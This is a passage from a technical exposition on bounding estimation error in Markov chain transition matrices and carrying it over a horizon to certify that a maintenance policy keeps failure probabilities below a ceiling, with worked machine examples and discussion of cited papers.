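The lower end is 0 when $x = 0$, and the upper end is 1 when $x = n$. For 4 failures in 200 steps and τ = 0.05, the interval runs from 0.0055 to 0.0504, so the true failure probability could be two and a half times the estimate of 0.02. To cover all six of the machine's uncertain entries at once, the analyst sets τ to 0.05/6. With 88 failures in 4,400 steps, the interval is then 0.0149 to 0.0263, less than a third as wide as the range the L1 bound allows.

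With three outcomes, the intervals also give a better L1 bound than Weissman's inequality. The three errors in a column sum to zero, so the L1 error is exactly twice the largest of them in absolute value. Weissman's six sets correspond to the same six events, in which one of the three entries is too high or too low, and both methods allow each event a probability of 1/240. They differ only in that Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a frequency can have. At $n = 4{,}400$, the intervals limit the L1 error to about 0.025 for the Good column and 0.040 for the Worn column, compared with 0.050 for each under Weissman's inequality.

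This advantage shrinks as the number of outcomes grows, because intervals for single entries don't control how errors combine across a set. Weissman's inequality suits a column with many outcomes of moderate probability, and Clopper–Pearson intervals suit one where a few small entries determine the verdict. Keeping an interval for every entry gives an interval model, from which analysts can compute tighter margins than from ε alone.

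### Covering every column at once

By Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, it is enough that the failure probabilities of the separate bounds add up to at most δ, even if the errors in different columns are dependent. For a model with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Chow and colleagues divide δ equally among all state-action pairs. A pair with $N(s,a)$ observations then gets the limit

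$$e(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)} \ln \frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta}}.$$

The number of pairs appears only inside the logarithm, so the limits grow slowly as more pairs are covered. Going from two pairs to 1,000, with three outcomes each and δ = 0.05, makes each limit only 46% larger. The number of possible next states has a much larger effect. With 100 states and 10 actions, and every state a possible successor, a limit of 0.05 requires about 63,400 observations of each pair, or over 63 million in all.

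If the analyst chose the policy without using the same data, the error bound needs to cover only the columns that the policy uses. In the machine example, there are two. A randomised policy needs no extra allowance, because its column is an average of the actions' columns and its L1 error is at most the same average of their errors.

Chow and colleagues keep a separate error limit for each pair, which is better than reporting only the largest. If only the largest were reported, a pair with 50 observations would set ε for the whole matrix, even if the policy rarely used that pair.

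Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply the union bound to individual transition probabilities, of which there can be up to $|S|^2|A|$. They use the resulting intervals to build shields, which stop a learning program from taking actions that would break a probabilistic safety limit. In three simulated environments, with overall confidence 0.95 and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the shields built with intervals met the limit. Shields that treated the estimates as exact frequently broke it at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the reported success rates are rough. At the smallest sample sizes, the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield, much as wide margins leave a policy unresolved.

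### Records from a running system

Weissman's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval assume a fixed number of independent draws from each column. A simulator that can start in any state provides such draws, but in records from a working machine the number of draws from each column is random, because it depends on how often the machine happens to visit each state.

Deciding when to stop recording based on the data can badly bias the estimate. Suppose a simpler machine fails with probability 0.02 at every step, and the observer stops at the first failure. If the first failure occurs at step $N$, the estimated failure probability is $1/N$. Over many repetitions, this estimate averages about 0.08, four times the true value, because early failures give very high estimates. If the observer instead stops once the data look good enough, the estimate is too low on average.

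We can imagine that a stack of cards was drawn for each state before the machine started, with each card naming a next state. At each step, the machine takes the top card from its current state's stack and moves to the state named on it. This produces the same random process as the Markov chain. The first 4,400 cards of the Good stack are independent draws, so the inequality applies to them. It doesn't automatically apply to the cards the machine used, because the number of cards used depends on the next states they name.

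The analyst can avoid the problem by fixing $n$ in advance and using exactly the first $n$ steps out of each state, in chronological order. If the records contain fewer, the analyst issues no certificate. The chance of issuing one with a false bound is then at most δ, whatever the reason for stopping. Under the estimated matrix, a machine that runs until it fails makes 5.3 steps out of Worn on average, so collecting 4,400 such steps takes about 825 machines.

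Using all the records, however many there turn out to be, requires a looser bound, because the bound must hold for every possible $n$ at once. The analyst can ensure this by replacing δ with $\delta/(n(n+1))$, since these shares sum to δ over all $n$. For the machine's two columns at $n = 4{,}400$, ε rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The analyst may then check the data after every step and stop at any time.

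Leskelä and Dreveton (2026), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, analyse dependent records directly. Earlier work almost always assumed a single chain that starts in its long-run distribution and follows the model exactly. They allow $M$ independent paths of $T$ steps, which may start anywhere and may follow slightly different matrices. If all paths follow the same matrix and start in its long-run distribution, their bound on the one-step error is

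$$7\sqrt{\frac{|S|\ln(4|S|/\delta)}{\pi_{\min} M T}},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time that the chain spends in its rarest state. The theorem also requires enough data relative to how quickly the chain forgets its starting point.

The formula has practical limits for certification. It requires that the chain can return to every state, which excludes the original machine but not the one with replacement. That machine spends about 2.3% of its time in Failed, and for δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 14 million steps to bring the bound to 0.05. If we treat all three columns as unknown and cover every possible $n$ as above, about 20,600 visits to the rarest state are enough, which takes about 890,000 steps on average. Leskelä and Dreveton expect their rates to be optimal but not their constants to be sharp. The analyst also needs outside evidence about $\pi_{\min}$ and the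 speed of forgetting, because both are properties of the true chain. The theorem fixes $M$ and $T$ in advance, so it doesn't cover adaptive stopping.

The paper's treatment of bad records is its more useful part for an operator. If a fraction of the paths is arbitrary, for instance because of mislabelled machines, the paper's bound grows by 4 times that fraction divided by $\pi_{\min}$. One bad path in a thousand would add 0.17 for the machine with replacement. Adding paths doesn't shrink this term unless the share of bad paths falls. In the paper's simulations, when the paths' matrices varied slightly around a common target, splitting the same 10,000 observations into more, shorter paths improved the estimate, up to about 100 paths. When all paths shared one matrix, the split made little difference.

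### States and transitions with no data

If the records contain no step out of some state, the data don't restrict that state's column. Software still has to fill it, and Leskelä and Dreveton use equal probabilities for all next states. This gives a valid column, so the finished matrix doesn't show that it is a guess. Its L1 error can be as large as 4/3 in a model with three states, and this maximum approaches 2 as the number of states grows. For an arbitrary placeholder, the only safe limit is 2, the greatest L1 distance between any two distributions. A formula's result should be reduced to 2 if it is larger, which matters for the machine's columns when $n$ is 1 or 2.

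Untried actions leave the same gap. If past crews never overhauled a Worn machine, their records don't show what an overhaul does to one, however many years they cover. If a single ε bounds the error for the whole matrix, one such column raises it to 2. If each column has its own limit, the column's effect on the guarantee depends on how often the policy reaches that state.

A count of zero for one transition is less serious. If none of 4,400 steps led to a certain state, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, with the same τ as before, is 0.0012. But the upper end is never zero, so no amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. This matters over long horizons and for properties that depend on which states the system can reach.

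A common workaround, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain, is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$. If the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, there can be no other next state. In the machine's Good column at $n = 4{,}400$, they add up to about 0.972, so this test excludes only unseen transitions with a probability above 0.028. A direct calculation is much stronger, because the chance of never seeing a given transition of probability 0.01 in 4,400 steps is $0.99^{4400}$, less than one in $10^{19}$. Both conclusions depend on $p_{\min}$, which can't be determined from the data.

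### Models fitted to aggregate frequencies

Some records don't track individual machines. A fleet manager may know only that 80% of the machines were Good this week and 79% the next, but not which ones changed. The analyst then has pairs of distributions instead of transition counts, and looks for a matrix that maps each distribution to the next. Vides fits such models by constrained least squares, minimising the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed distributions, subject to nonnegative entries, columns that sum to 1 and zeros for impossible transitions.

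A close fit doesn't imply a small ε. Suppose the fleet with replacement has settled into its long-run mix of about 85.3% Good, 12.4% Worn and 2.3% Failed, so every week's figures are the same. The true matrix reproduces these figures exactly, but so does the identity matrix, in which no machine ever changes state. The identity matrix therefore has zero prediction error, yet its Failed column is (0, 0, 1) while the true one is (1, 0, 0), so its one-step error is 2.

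Knowing that the crew replaces every failed machine rules out the identity matrix, but many other candidates remain. One lowers a Good machine's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.01 and raises a Worn machine's from 0.05 to about 0.119, with matching changes in their chances of being Good next. It produces the same weekly figures and differs from the true matrix by 0.14 in the Worn column.

Vides gives a rank condition under which at most one matrix fits the data exactly. The difference between two admissible matrices has columns that sum to zero, and it has zeros wherever a transition is impossible. If this difference maps every observed starting distribution to zero, the two matrices make identical predictions on all the data. The condition is that no nonzero difference of this kind does so. With three states and no other restrictions, this requires at least three starting distributions,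 none of them a weighted combination of the others. Each column the analyst already knows reduces the number by one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, a matrix with some zero entries can still be the only exact fit, if any change that preserves its predictions on the data would make an entry negative.

Data that only narrowly meet the condition can still give inaccurate columns. Suppose a fleet starts one week with 80% Good and 20% Worn machines, and another with 78% Good and 22% Worn. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the distributions that follow, solving for the columns gives $11y_1 - 10y_2$ for Good and $40y_2 - 39y_1$ for Worn. An L1 error of 0.001 in each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ can grow to 0.021 in the Good column and 0.079 in the Worn column. Starting one week with nearly all machines Good and another with nearly all Worn would remove most of this amplification.

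More varied data can't always separate the parts of a model. In Vides's models, the next distribution is a weighted sum of one part that depends on the present state and another that depends on how the operator allocates resources. Unless a structural restriction prevents it, the analyst can add the same vector to every column of the first part and subtract a suitable multiple of that vector from every column of the second without changing any prediction. Only restrictions from outside the data, such as known zeros, can then separate the two parts.

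In Vides's synthetic examples on personal training and inventory, the average L1 prediction error on held-out data was between 0.0027 and 0.0060, although some of the fitted matrices failed the rank condition. When he computed margins from the full matrix errors, every policy he had selected was unresolved. He notes that bounds on the predictions for a declared, finite set of policies would be enough for classification. Such bounds don't require the data to identify the matrix, but they cover only the policies in that set.

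## Carrying the error forward over the horizon

The one-step error limits how much probability the estimated model can misplace in a single step, but the operator's ceiling covers five steps. An error in the first step puts some probability in the wrong states. Later steps carry that probability forward and add errors of their own. The total after $t$ steps is the state-distribution error $e_t = \|\hat p_t - p_t\|_1$, where $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$ are the state distributions under the estimated and true models. A bound on $e_t$ gives a margin for an event.

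### The additive bound

At the next step, the estimated distribution is $\hat P \hat p_t$ and the true one is $P p_t$. Subtracting and adding $\hat P p_t$, the estimated matrix applied to the true distribution, splits the difference in two:

$$\hat P \hat p_t - P p_t = \hat P(\hat p_t - p_t) + (\hat P - P)\,p_t.$$

The first term is the old error after one more step of the estimated model. The second is the new error from using the wrong matrix for one step, and its L1 norm is at most ε.

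The old error can't grow, because a column-stochastic matrix never increases the L1 distance between two vectors. For any vector $x$,

$$\|\hat P x\|_1 = \sum_i \Big|\sum_j \hat P_{ij}x_j\Big| \le \sum_j |x_j| \sum_i \hat P_{ij} = \|x\|_1.$$

The last equality holds because each column sums to 1. If the estimate has too much probability in one state and too little in another, some of the excess and some of the shortfall may move to the same state and cancel. The step cannot increase the total excess or the total shortfall.

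Together the two terms give

$$e_{t+1} \le e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e_t \le e_0 + t\varepsilon.$$

The starting error $e_0$ is zero if the analyst knows the initial state. If there is a 5% chance that a machine recorded as Good is really Worn, $e_0$ is 0.10, and this bound still includes the full 0.10 at the end of the horizon.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on learned simulators, gives the same linear bound in the form $\min\{1, H\varepsilon\}$. It apparently measures both errors in total variation, so its ε is half of the one used here. The cap of 1 matters over long horizons. With an L1 error of 0.05 per step, the linear bound reaches the greatest possible distance after 40 steps and no longer restricts the true distribution.

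### From the state error to a margin

Let $A$ be any set of states, such as the single state Failed. As explained earlier, two distributions can't differ by more than half of their L1 distance in the probability of any one event. Hence

$$|\hat p_t(A) - p_t(A)| \le \frac{e_t}{2},$$

and $e_t/2$ is a valid margin for every event defined on the state at step $t$, however many states the event includes. From a known start, the additive bound gives a margin of $H\varepsilon/2$ for an event at the end of the horizon. For the machine it gives $2.5\,\varepsilon$, because a machine that fails at any time in the five steps is still Failed at step 5. Events that depend on the path are covered in this way only if the state records them.

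A limit on the largest per-step probability needs no extra allowance, because the estimated and true peaks differ by at most the largest per-step margin, even if they occur at different steps. Suppose the estimated probability peaks at step $t^*$. The true probability at $t^*$ is lower than that peak by at most the margin for that step, and the true peak is at least as high as the true probability at $t^*$. Exchanging the two models proves the other direction. Vides uses this bound for his cost limits, which apply to the worst step in a set.

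### When old errors fade

In many systems the past gradually stops mattering. The contraction coefficient κ measures how fast this happens. It is half the largest L1 distance between any two columns of the estimated matrix:

$$\kappa = \tfrac12 \max_{i,j} \|\hat P_{\cdot i} - \hat P_{\cdot j}\|_1.$$

κ is 0 when all columns are equal, meaning the next state doesn't depend on the present one, and 1 when two columns have no next state in common.

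To see why κ limits the old error, pair each bit of excess probability in $\hat p_t - p_t$ with an equal bit of shortfall. Before the step, the two members of a pair are in different states $i$ and $j$, so each unit of paired probability contributes 2 to the L1 distance. After the step, it contributes at most $\|\hat P_{\cdot i} - \hat P_{\cdot j}\|_1$, which is no more than $2\kappa$. Adding up the pairs shows that the old error shrinks to at most $\kappa e_t$, and the recursion becomes

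$$e_{t+1} \le \kappa e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad e_t \le \kappa^t e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\kappa^t}{1-\kappa} \quad (\kappa<1).$$

The fraction is the geometric sum $1 + \kappa + \dots + \kappa^{t-1}$, so the error from a known start is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\kappa)$ for any horizon.

The analyst can compute κ exactly because it comes from $\hat P$. This is a reason to add and subtract $\hat P p_t$ rather than $P \hat p_t$. With the second choice, the old error would be multiplied by the true matrix $P$, whose contraction coefficient is unknown.

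For the machine with replacement, the Worn and Failed columns are the furthest apart, and κ is 0.5. The margin for any event at a single step is then at most ε, however long the horizon is. Suppose the operator wants the probability of finding this machine Failed to stay at or below 0.05 at each of the next 50 steps. The estimated probability peaks at about 0.0233, which leaves 0.0267 for the margin. With Weissman's inequality and the two uncertain columns treated as before, about 15,300 observations per column are enough. The additive bound gives a margin of $25\varepsilon$ at step 50 and requires about 9.6 million per column.

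The original machine gains much less. Its Good column shares only 0.02 of its probability with the Failed column, so κ is 0.98. A machine that the model wrongly places in Failed stays there, so later steps don't correct the mistake. If a Good machine could only fail by first becoming Worn, the two columns would share no probability and κ would be 1, so only the additive bound would remain.

### Models with outside inputs

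Vides builds the fading into his model, which combines the effects of the present state and of the operator's allocation of resources:

$$p_{t+1} = \alpha W_{\nu_t} p_t + (1-\alpha) V_{\nu_t} u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, a vector of resource shares that sum to 1. The regime $\nu_t$ is the operating condition at step $t$ and determines which pair of column-stochastic matrices $W$ and $V$ applies. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

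Now run the estimated and the true model with the same inputs, regimes and weight. Adding and subtracting the estimated matrices applied to the true state works as before, except that the input terms cancel in the part that carries the old error. What remains of that part is $\alpha \hat W_{\nu_t}(\hat p_t - p_t)$, whose norm is at most $\alpha e_t$. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest L1 error in any column of the two matrices for the regime at step $t$, then

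$$e_{t+1} \le \alpha e_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad e_t \le \alpha^t e_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \alpha^{t-1-k}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

The sum allows a different error for each regime and gives recent errors the most weight. In Vides's calibration α is 0.65, so at most 12% of an error remains five steps after it enters the state distribution. A poorly estimated regime therefore does little harm if the system left it long before the event that matters.

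This is a special case of the contracting bound. For a fixed input, the model's transition matrix is $\alpha W$ with the same vector added to every column. Adding a shared vector doesn't change the distances between columns, so the contraction coefficient is α times that of $W$. Vides uses α alone, which is safe. An analyst who also computes the coefficient of $\hat W$ may get a smaller margin without more data.

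The model computes the distributions of returns and costs from the state and the input, each with its own weight and matrices. The error in each distribution is therefore at most its weight times $e_t$, plus the one-step error of its output matrices. The calibration uses weights of 0.70 for returns and 0.80 for costs. With an error of 0.05 in all matrices, the margins after twelve steps from a known start are about 0.075 and 0.082, respectively. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly divides the error in expected rewards into a "response error", from wrong rewards in a given state, and a "state-displacement error", which is at most a fixed multiple of $e_t$.

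The cancellation fails if the two runs have different inputs. This can happen when the policy reacts to the state, because the two models may be in different states, so such policies need a separate argument. The weight α must also be the same in both models. Vides fixes α in his experiments and estimates only the matrices, so an analyst who also estimates α has to account for its error separately.

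### Earlier work on perturbed chains

Mathematicians studied the effect of changing a Markov chain's transition matrix long before anyone wanted to certify policies this way. They mostly asked how the change affects the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state. Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott (2016), in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains*, trace the question to a 1968 paper by Schweitzer. Many later results bound the shift in the stationary distribution by the size of the change in the matrix times a "condition number" that depends on the original chain.

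For a two-state chain that leaves its states with probabilities $p$ and $q$, one of these condition numbers is $1/(p+q)$. If $p+q$ is at most 1, the contraction coefficient $\kappa$ is $1-p-q$, so $1/(1-\kappa)$ is also $1/(p+q)$. *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (2026) describes the classical bounds as the product of a worst one-step error and a scale for how long the chain's past continues to affect it. The ceiling $\varepsilon/(1-\kappa)$ also has this form.

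A certificate needs a bound at a given step, and such bounds came out of work on how quickly chains converge. Škulj (2018), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, credits the contraction coefficient for total variation to Dobrushin and the general definition to Seneta. Mitrophanov (2005), in *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, derived sensitivity bounds from the coefficient of the matrix for several steps at once. Škulj adapted that derivation to chains whose probabilities are known only to lie in a set. For an ordinary chain his result reads

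$$e_t \le \kappa_t e_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \kappa_i,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the contraction coefficient of $\hat P^i$ and $\kappa_0 = 1$.

Since $\kappa_i$ is never larger than $\kappa^i$, this bound is at least as good as the geometric sum, and it can be much tighter when κ is 1. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a ring of states where the chain either stays put or moves to one of the two neighbouring states. On a ring of six or more states, two opposite states have no next state in common, so κ is 1 and the geometric sum grows like the additive bound. After enough steps, the chain can reach a common state from any two starting states, so $\kappa_i$ drops below 1 and the sum of the $\kappa_i$ converges. Convergence is slower on larger rings, and one of the condition numbers that Abbas and colleagues compare grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

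For the original machine, $\kappa_i$ is the estimated probability that a Good machine survives $i$ steps. The sum over five steps is 4.79, compared with 4.80 for powers of 0.98 and 5 for the additive bound. Each new error is weighted by the estimated probability that a Good machine would survive until the horizon ends, and the sum is close to 5 because most machines do.

Mao and Song (2020), in *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains*, extend such results to general state spaces. They start from an identity that, for matrices with columns as used here, reads

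$$\hat P^t - P^t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \hat P^{\,t-1-k}(\hat P - P)P^k.$$

Written out in full, the recursion is a sum in which each term represents the error from one step, made after $k$ steps of the true chain and carried to step $t$ by the estimated matrix. One published corollary uses the same contraction coefficient but gives twice the geometric sum, because it first bounds the unperturbed chain's distance from its stationary distribution. The pairing argument avoids this step for a finite chain with κ below 1, so an analyst who used the corollary would report a margin twice as large as necessary.

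### Counting the probability that two models share

The additive bound can exceed 2, the maximum possible L1 distance, so it must overstate the error over long horizons. Lobel and Parr remove this excess by tracking the probability mass on which the two models agree.

Let the shared probability in state $s$ at step $t$ be the smaller of $\hat p_t(s)$ and $p_t(s)$, and let $c_t$ be its total over all states. As noted earlier, this overlap equals $1 - e_t/2$. Consider the shared probability in one state. In the next step, each model distributes it according to its own column for that state. The two columns are at most ε apart, so they overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, and at least that fraction of the probability stays shared. This holds for every state, so

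$$c_{t+1} \ge \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)c_t.$$

From a common start $c_0 = 1$, and after $t$ steps the models share at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ of the probability. The margin for any event at step $t$ is then

$$\frac{e_t}{2} \le 1 - \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^t.$$

We can picture a real machine and a simulated one that start together and make the same move whenever possible. At each step they separate with probability at most ε/2. The overlap bound is the probability that they have separated by step $t$, if separated machines never meet again. The additive bound adds another ε/2 at every step, even for pairs that have already separated, so it can exceed 1.

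Lobel and Parr's printed proof makes a mistake when it combines the states into one inequality. It multiplies the total shared probability by the largest overlap between matching columns, but it should use the smallest. The machine's Failed column is exact and has an overlap of 1, so using the largest would imply that the two models never lose any shared probability. The result still holds because even the smallest overlap is at least $1-\varepsilon/2$.

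Their two-state example shows that no bound based only on ε and $t$ can be smaller. In one model, the chain never leaves its starting state. In the other, it moves from the first state to the second with probability ε/2 at each step and never returns. The columns for the first state are exactly ε apart. If the chain starts in the first state, the probability that it is still there at step $t$ is 1 in the first model and $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ in the second, so the gap equals the bound.

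The dangerous case for an operator is one where failure is impossible in the model but has probability ε/2 per step in the real system. With ε = 0.05, the probability of failure within twelve steps is 0 in the model and 0.26 in the real system.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr to argue that the analysis can't be tightened further, so improvements must come from how the simulator is trained. This holds if the analyst uses only ε and the horizon, but the analyst can also compute κ from the estimated matrix. From a common start, the overlap bound equals $(\varepsilon/2)$ times the geometric sum with $1-\varepsilon/2$ in place of κ. The contracting bound is smaller whenever κ is below $1-\varepsilon/2$ and the horizon is longer than one step. In the dangerous case above, the estimated model has two permanent states,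 so κ is 1 and contraction doesn't tighten the bound.

The following table gives the margin for an event at a single step when ε is 0.05 and both models start from the same distribution.

| Bound | Formula for the margin | $H=12$ | $H=40$ | $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $\min\{1, H\varepsilon/2\}$ | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap | $1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^H$ | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Contracting, κ = 0.65 | $\dfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\dfrac{1-\kappa^H}{1-\kappa}$ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

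At twelve steps, replacing the additive bound with the overlap bound reduces the margin by about an eighth, while contraction at this rate reduces it by three quarters. The overlap bound requires nothing extra and is never worse than the additive one from a common start, so there is no reason to report the additive figure in a certificate. But neither bound is much use over a hundred steps unless ε is very small.

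### Events and summed rewards

Most of the reinforcement-learning literature bounds the error in a total reward rather than in the probability of an event. If the reward at each of $H$ steps lies between 0 and 1, and the model has the right rewards, the finite-horizon simulation lemma limits the error in the expected total to

$$\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{4}.$$

This is the sum of the additive margins $t\varepsilon/2$ for $t = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$. Each step's margin grows linearly with time, so their sum grows quadratically with $H$. A single event gives a reward of at most 1, at one step, so only that step's margin counts and the growth is linear.

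Lobel and Parr replace each additive margin in the sum with the overlap margin, which gives

$$H - \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^H\right).$$

For ε = 0.05 and twelve steps, the two bounds are 1.65 and 1.52, out of a possible total of 12. Over 100 steps they are about 124 and 63. The first exceeds the largest total any policy could earn, so it rules out nothing. The tight bound grows quadratically only while the error is small. Once the models share little probability, each further step can add at most 1 to the error, so the bound grows linearly.

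Error compounds in the same way with discounting, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. In *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the discounted lemma, with a bound of $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$ for rewards between 0 and 1 and no reward error. They describe this growth as quadratic in the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the bound on the error is 247.5, even though the value being estimated can't exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's discounted bound is about 71. Luo and colleagues also say this compounding is why some researchers simulate only short runs in a learned model, of fewer than ten steps or so.

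The summed-reward formula gives a valid but needlessly large margin for a limit on the probability of an event. It is valid because the probability of an event at one step is the expected value of a reward received only at that step. But the formula allows for a reward at every step, so over twelve steps with ε = 0.05 it gives a margin above 1, when the correct margin is at most 0.26. The formula does suit a limit on an expected total, such as the expected number of steps that a machine spends in Failed. If the chain contracts, the margin for such a total grows only linearly from a common start, by at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\kappa))$ per step.

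### How much data the machine needs

In the alternative matrix from before, one percentage point of probability moves from Good to Failed in both uncertain columns. Here ε is 0.02, and we can compare the actual state-distribution error with the three bounds.

| Step | Actual $e_t$ | Contracting, κ = 0.98 | Overlap | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.0390 | 0.0396 | 0.0398 | 0.0400 |
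| 3 | 0.0569 | 0.0588 | 0.0594 | 0.0600 |
| 4 | 0.0738 | 0.0776 | 0.0788 | 0.0800 |
| 5 | 0.0897 | 0.0961 | 0.0980 | 0.1000 |

The two failure probabilities differ by 0.0449, which is half of the last actual error. The additive bound gives a margin of 0.05, only 11% larger. The bound overstates the difference slightly because little shared probability disappears and few machines fail over five steps with a small ε.

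With the operator's ceiling of 0.15, the margin can be at most 0.0416. The additive margin is $2.5\,\varepsilon$, so the routine passes if ε is at most 0.01663. Weissman's inequality gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{10.96/n}$ when each of the two columns has $n$ observations, so $n$ must be about 39,600. For the overlap bound, solving $1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^5 = 0.0416$ gives an ε of 0.01692, which lowers $n$ to about 38,300. The contracting bound allows an ε of 0.01731 and needs about 36,600. All three counts assume that the estimated columns stay the same as more records are added.

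These are large numbers for a model with three states. Each machine averages 5.3 steps out of Worn, so collecting 39,600 such steps takes about 7,400 machines. With the 4,400 observations per column considered earlier, ε is 0.05 and the additive margin is 0.125. The true failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.233, so the routine's acceptability is unresolved.

Propagating the error more tightly can't reduce these requirements much. Among all matrices whose Good and Worn columns lie within ε of the estimates, the highest failure probability comes from moving ε/2 from Good to Failed in both columns. Calculating that worst case exactly allows an ε of about 0.0185, which still requires about 32,000 observations per column. The L1 bound itself is the larger source of looseness, because it allows an error of ε/2 in the failure entries even when the records constrain those entries far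 more closely.

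## Policies that react to the state and events that depend on the whole path

The margins so far cover events at a single step. The faster-fading bound for models with outside inputs also assumes that the estimated and true runs receive the same inputs. Operators often need more than this, because a crew inspects a machine before deciding what to do with it, and a limit on downtime applies to every step up to the horizon.

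The overlap bound still holds when a policy reacts to one individual's state, as when a crew overhauls a machine because that machine is Worn. A fleet manager who hires a second crew because 15% of all machines are Worn is reacting to the distribution of the whole population. An error in the estimated distribution then changes the inputs, and the analyst needs a different bound.

### Reacting to one machine's own history

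Suppose again that a real machine and a simulated one start in the same state, and that they have had the same states and actions up to step $t$. A policy that uses only this history chooses the same action for both. If it randomises, we can let both machines use the same random draw. Each machine then draws its next state from its own model's column for that state and action. The two columns are at most ε apart, so they overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon/2$.

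We can link the two draws so that the machines move together as often as possible. With probability equal to the overlap, we draw one next state from the shared part of the columns and give it to both machines. Otherwise, we draw each machine's next state from the part of its column that exceeds the other machine's column. Each machine still follows its own model exactly, but their histories stay identical for another step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, and over the whole horizon with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^H$.

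If the histories agree, any event $A$ on the path happens to both machines or to neither. Its two probabilities can differ only because of runs in which the machines separate, so

$$|\hat{\Pr}(A) - \Pr(A)| \le 1 - \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^H.$$

This margin is the same as for an event at step $H$ alone, but it also covers events such as failing twice or being Worn for three steps in a row.

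Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for Markov chains without decisions. Their formula has ε where this one has ε/2 because they measure one-step error in total variation. They say the result extends to decision processes but don't write out the extension. The argument above does so for policies that use the full history, using linked draws. They also show, using nearly the same example as Lobel and Parr, that no bound based only on ε and the horizon can be smaller.

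Bian and Abate also interpret the largest gap between event probabilities as how easily an observer can tell the models apart. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two models to run, and an observer who knows both sees the whole path, the observer's best guess of which model ran is right with probability one half plus half the gap. With ε = 0.02 and five steps, the gap is at most 0.049, so the observer is right at most 52.5% of the time.

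Their case study estimates the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. They divide the weather model's continuous humidity variable into 1,000 cells. The simplified model gives 0.3654, and they report a tolerance of 0.003. But their theorem on the number of cells only guarantees an error of at most 0.002 per step, which would make the tolerance about 0.006. The exact answer is 0.3658, which is well within both tolerances.

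The columns have to be close for every set of next states, which a bound in L1 distance ensures. Some older definitions compare only the probabilities of moving into groups of similar states. Bian and Abate show how this can fail with a long sequence of states, each nearly the same as its neighbours. Such a definition puts the whole sequence in one group, even though its two ends behave quite differently. Two starting states that lead to opposite ends then count as similar, but their probabilities of reaching a target within two steps can be 1 and 0.

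ε also has to cover every state-action pair that the policy might use after some history. Suppose the crew repairs a machine the first time it is Worn and overhauls it on later occasions. The Worn state then has two columns, one for each action, and the machine has three uncertain columns in all. Sharing δ = 0.05 among three columns instead of two raises the number of observations per column by about 7% for the same ε. The larger cost is a full set of observations of overhauls, without which ε is 2 and the margin is 1.

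Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, allow policies that base each action only on the full record of past actions and noisy observations of the state. The linked draws cover these policies too if the observation noise is the same in both models, because two machines in the same state can then produce the same reading. If the analyst has also estimated the noise, the machines can also separate at each reading. Kara and Yüksel define total variation as twice the largest gap in an event's probability, so their figures need no conversion to L1. They also point out that this distance is very strict for deterministic systems with continuous states. If two such models predict even slightly different next positions, the distance between the predictions is 2, and the path bound guarantees nothing.

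### A budget on running totals

Return to the budget for the machine with replacement, which allows at most two Worn steps in five, and suppose that the operator accepts a probability of at most 0.10 of exceeding it. With the counter of Worn steps in the state, the estimated model gives these probabilities from a Good start:

| Step | Count 0 | Count 1 | Count 2 | Count 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
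| 1 | 0.9200 | 0.0800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8480 | 0.1160 | 0.0360 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7816 | 0.1468 | 0.0554 | 0.0162 |
| 4 | 0.7204 | 0.1720 | 0.0739 | 0.0337 |
| 5 | 0.6640 | 0.1924 | 0.0909 | 0.0527 |

The last entry leaves 0.0473 for the margin. Setting $1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^5$ equal to 0.0473 gives ε = 0.0193. Under Weissman's inequality, achieving this ε requires about 29,500 observations in each of the two uncertain columns. The counter does not change ε.

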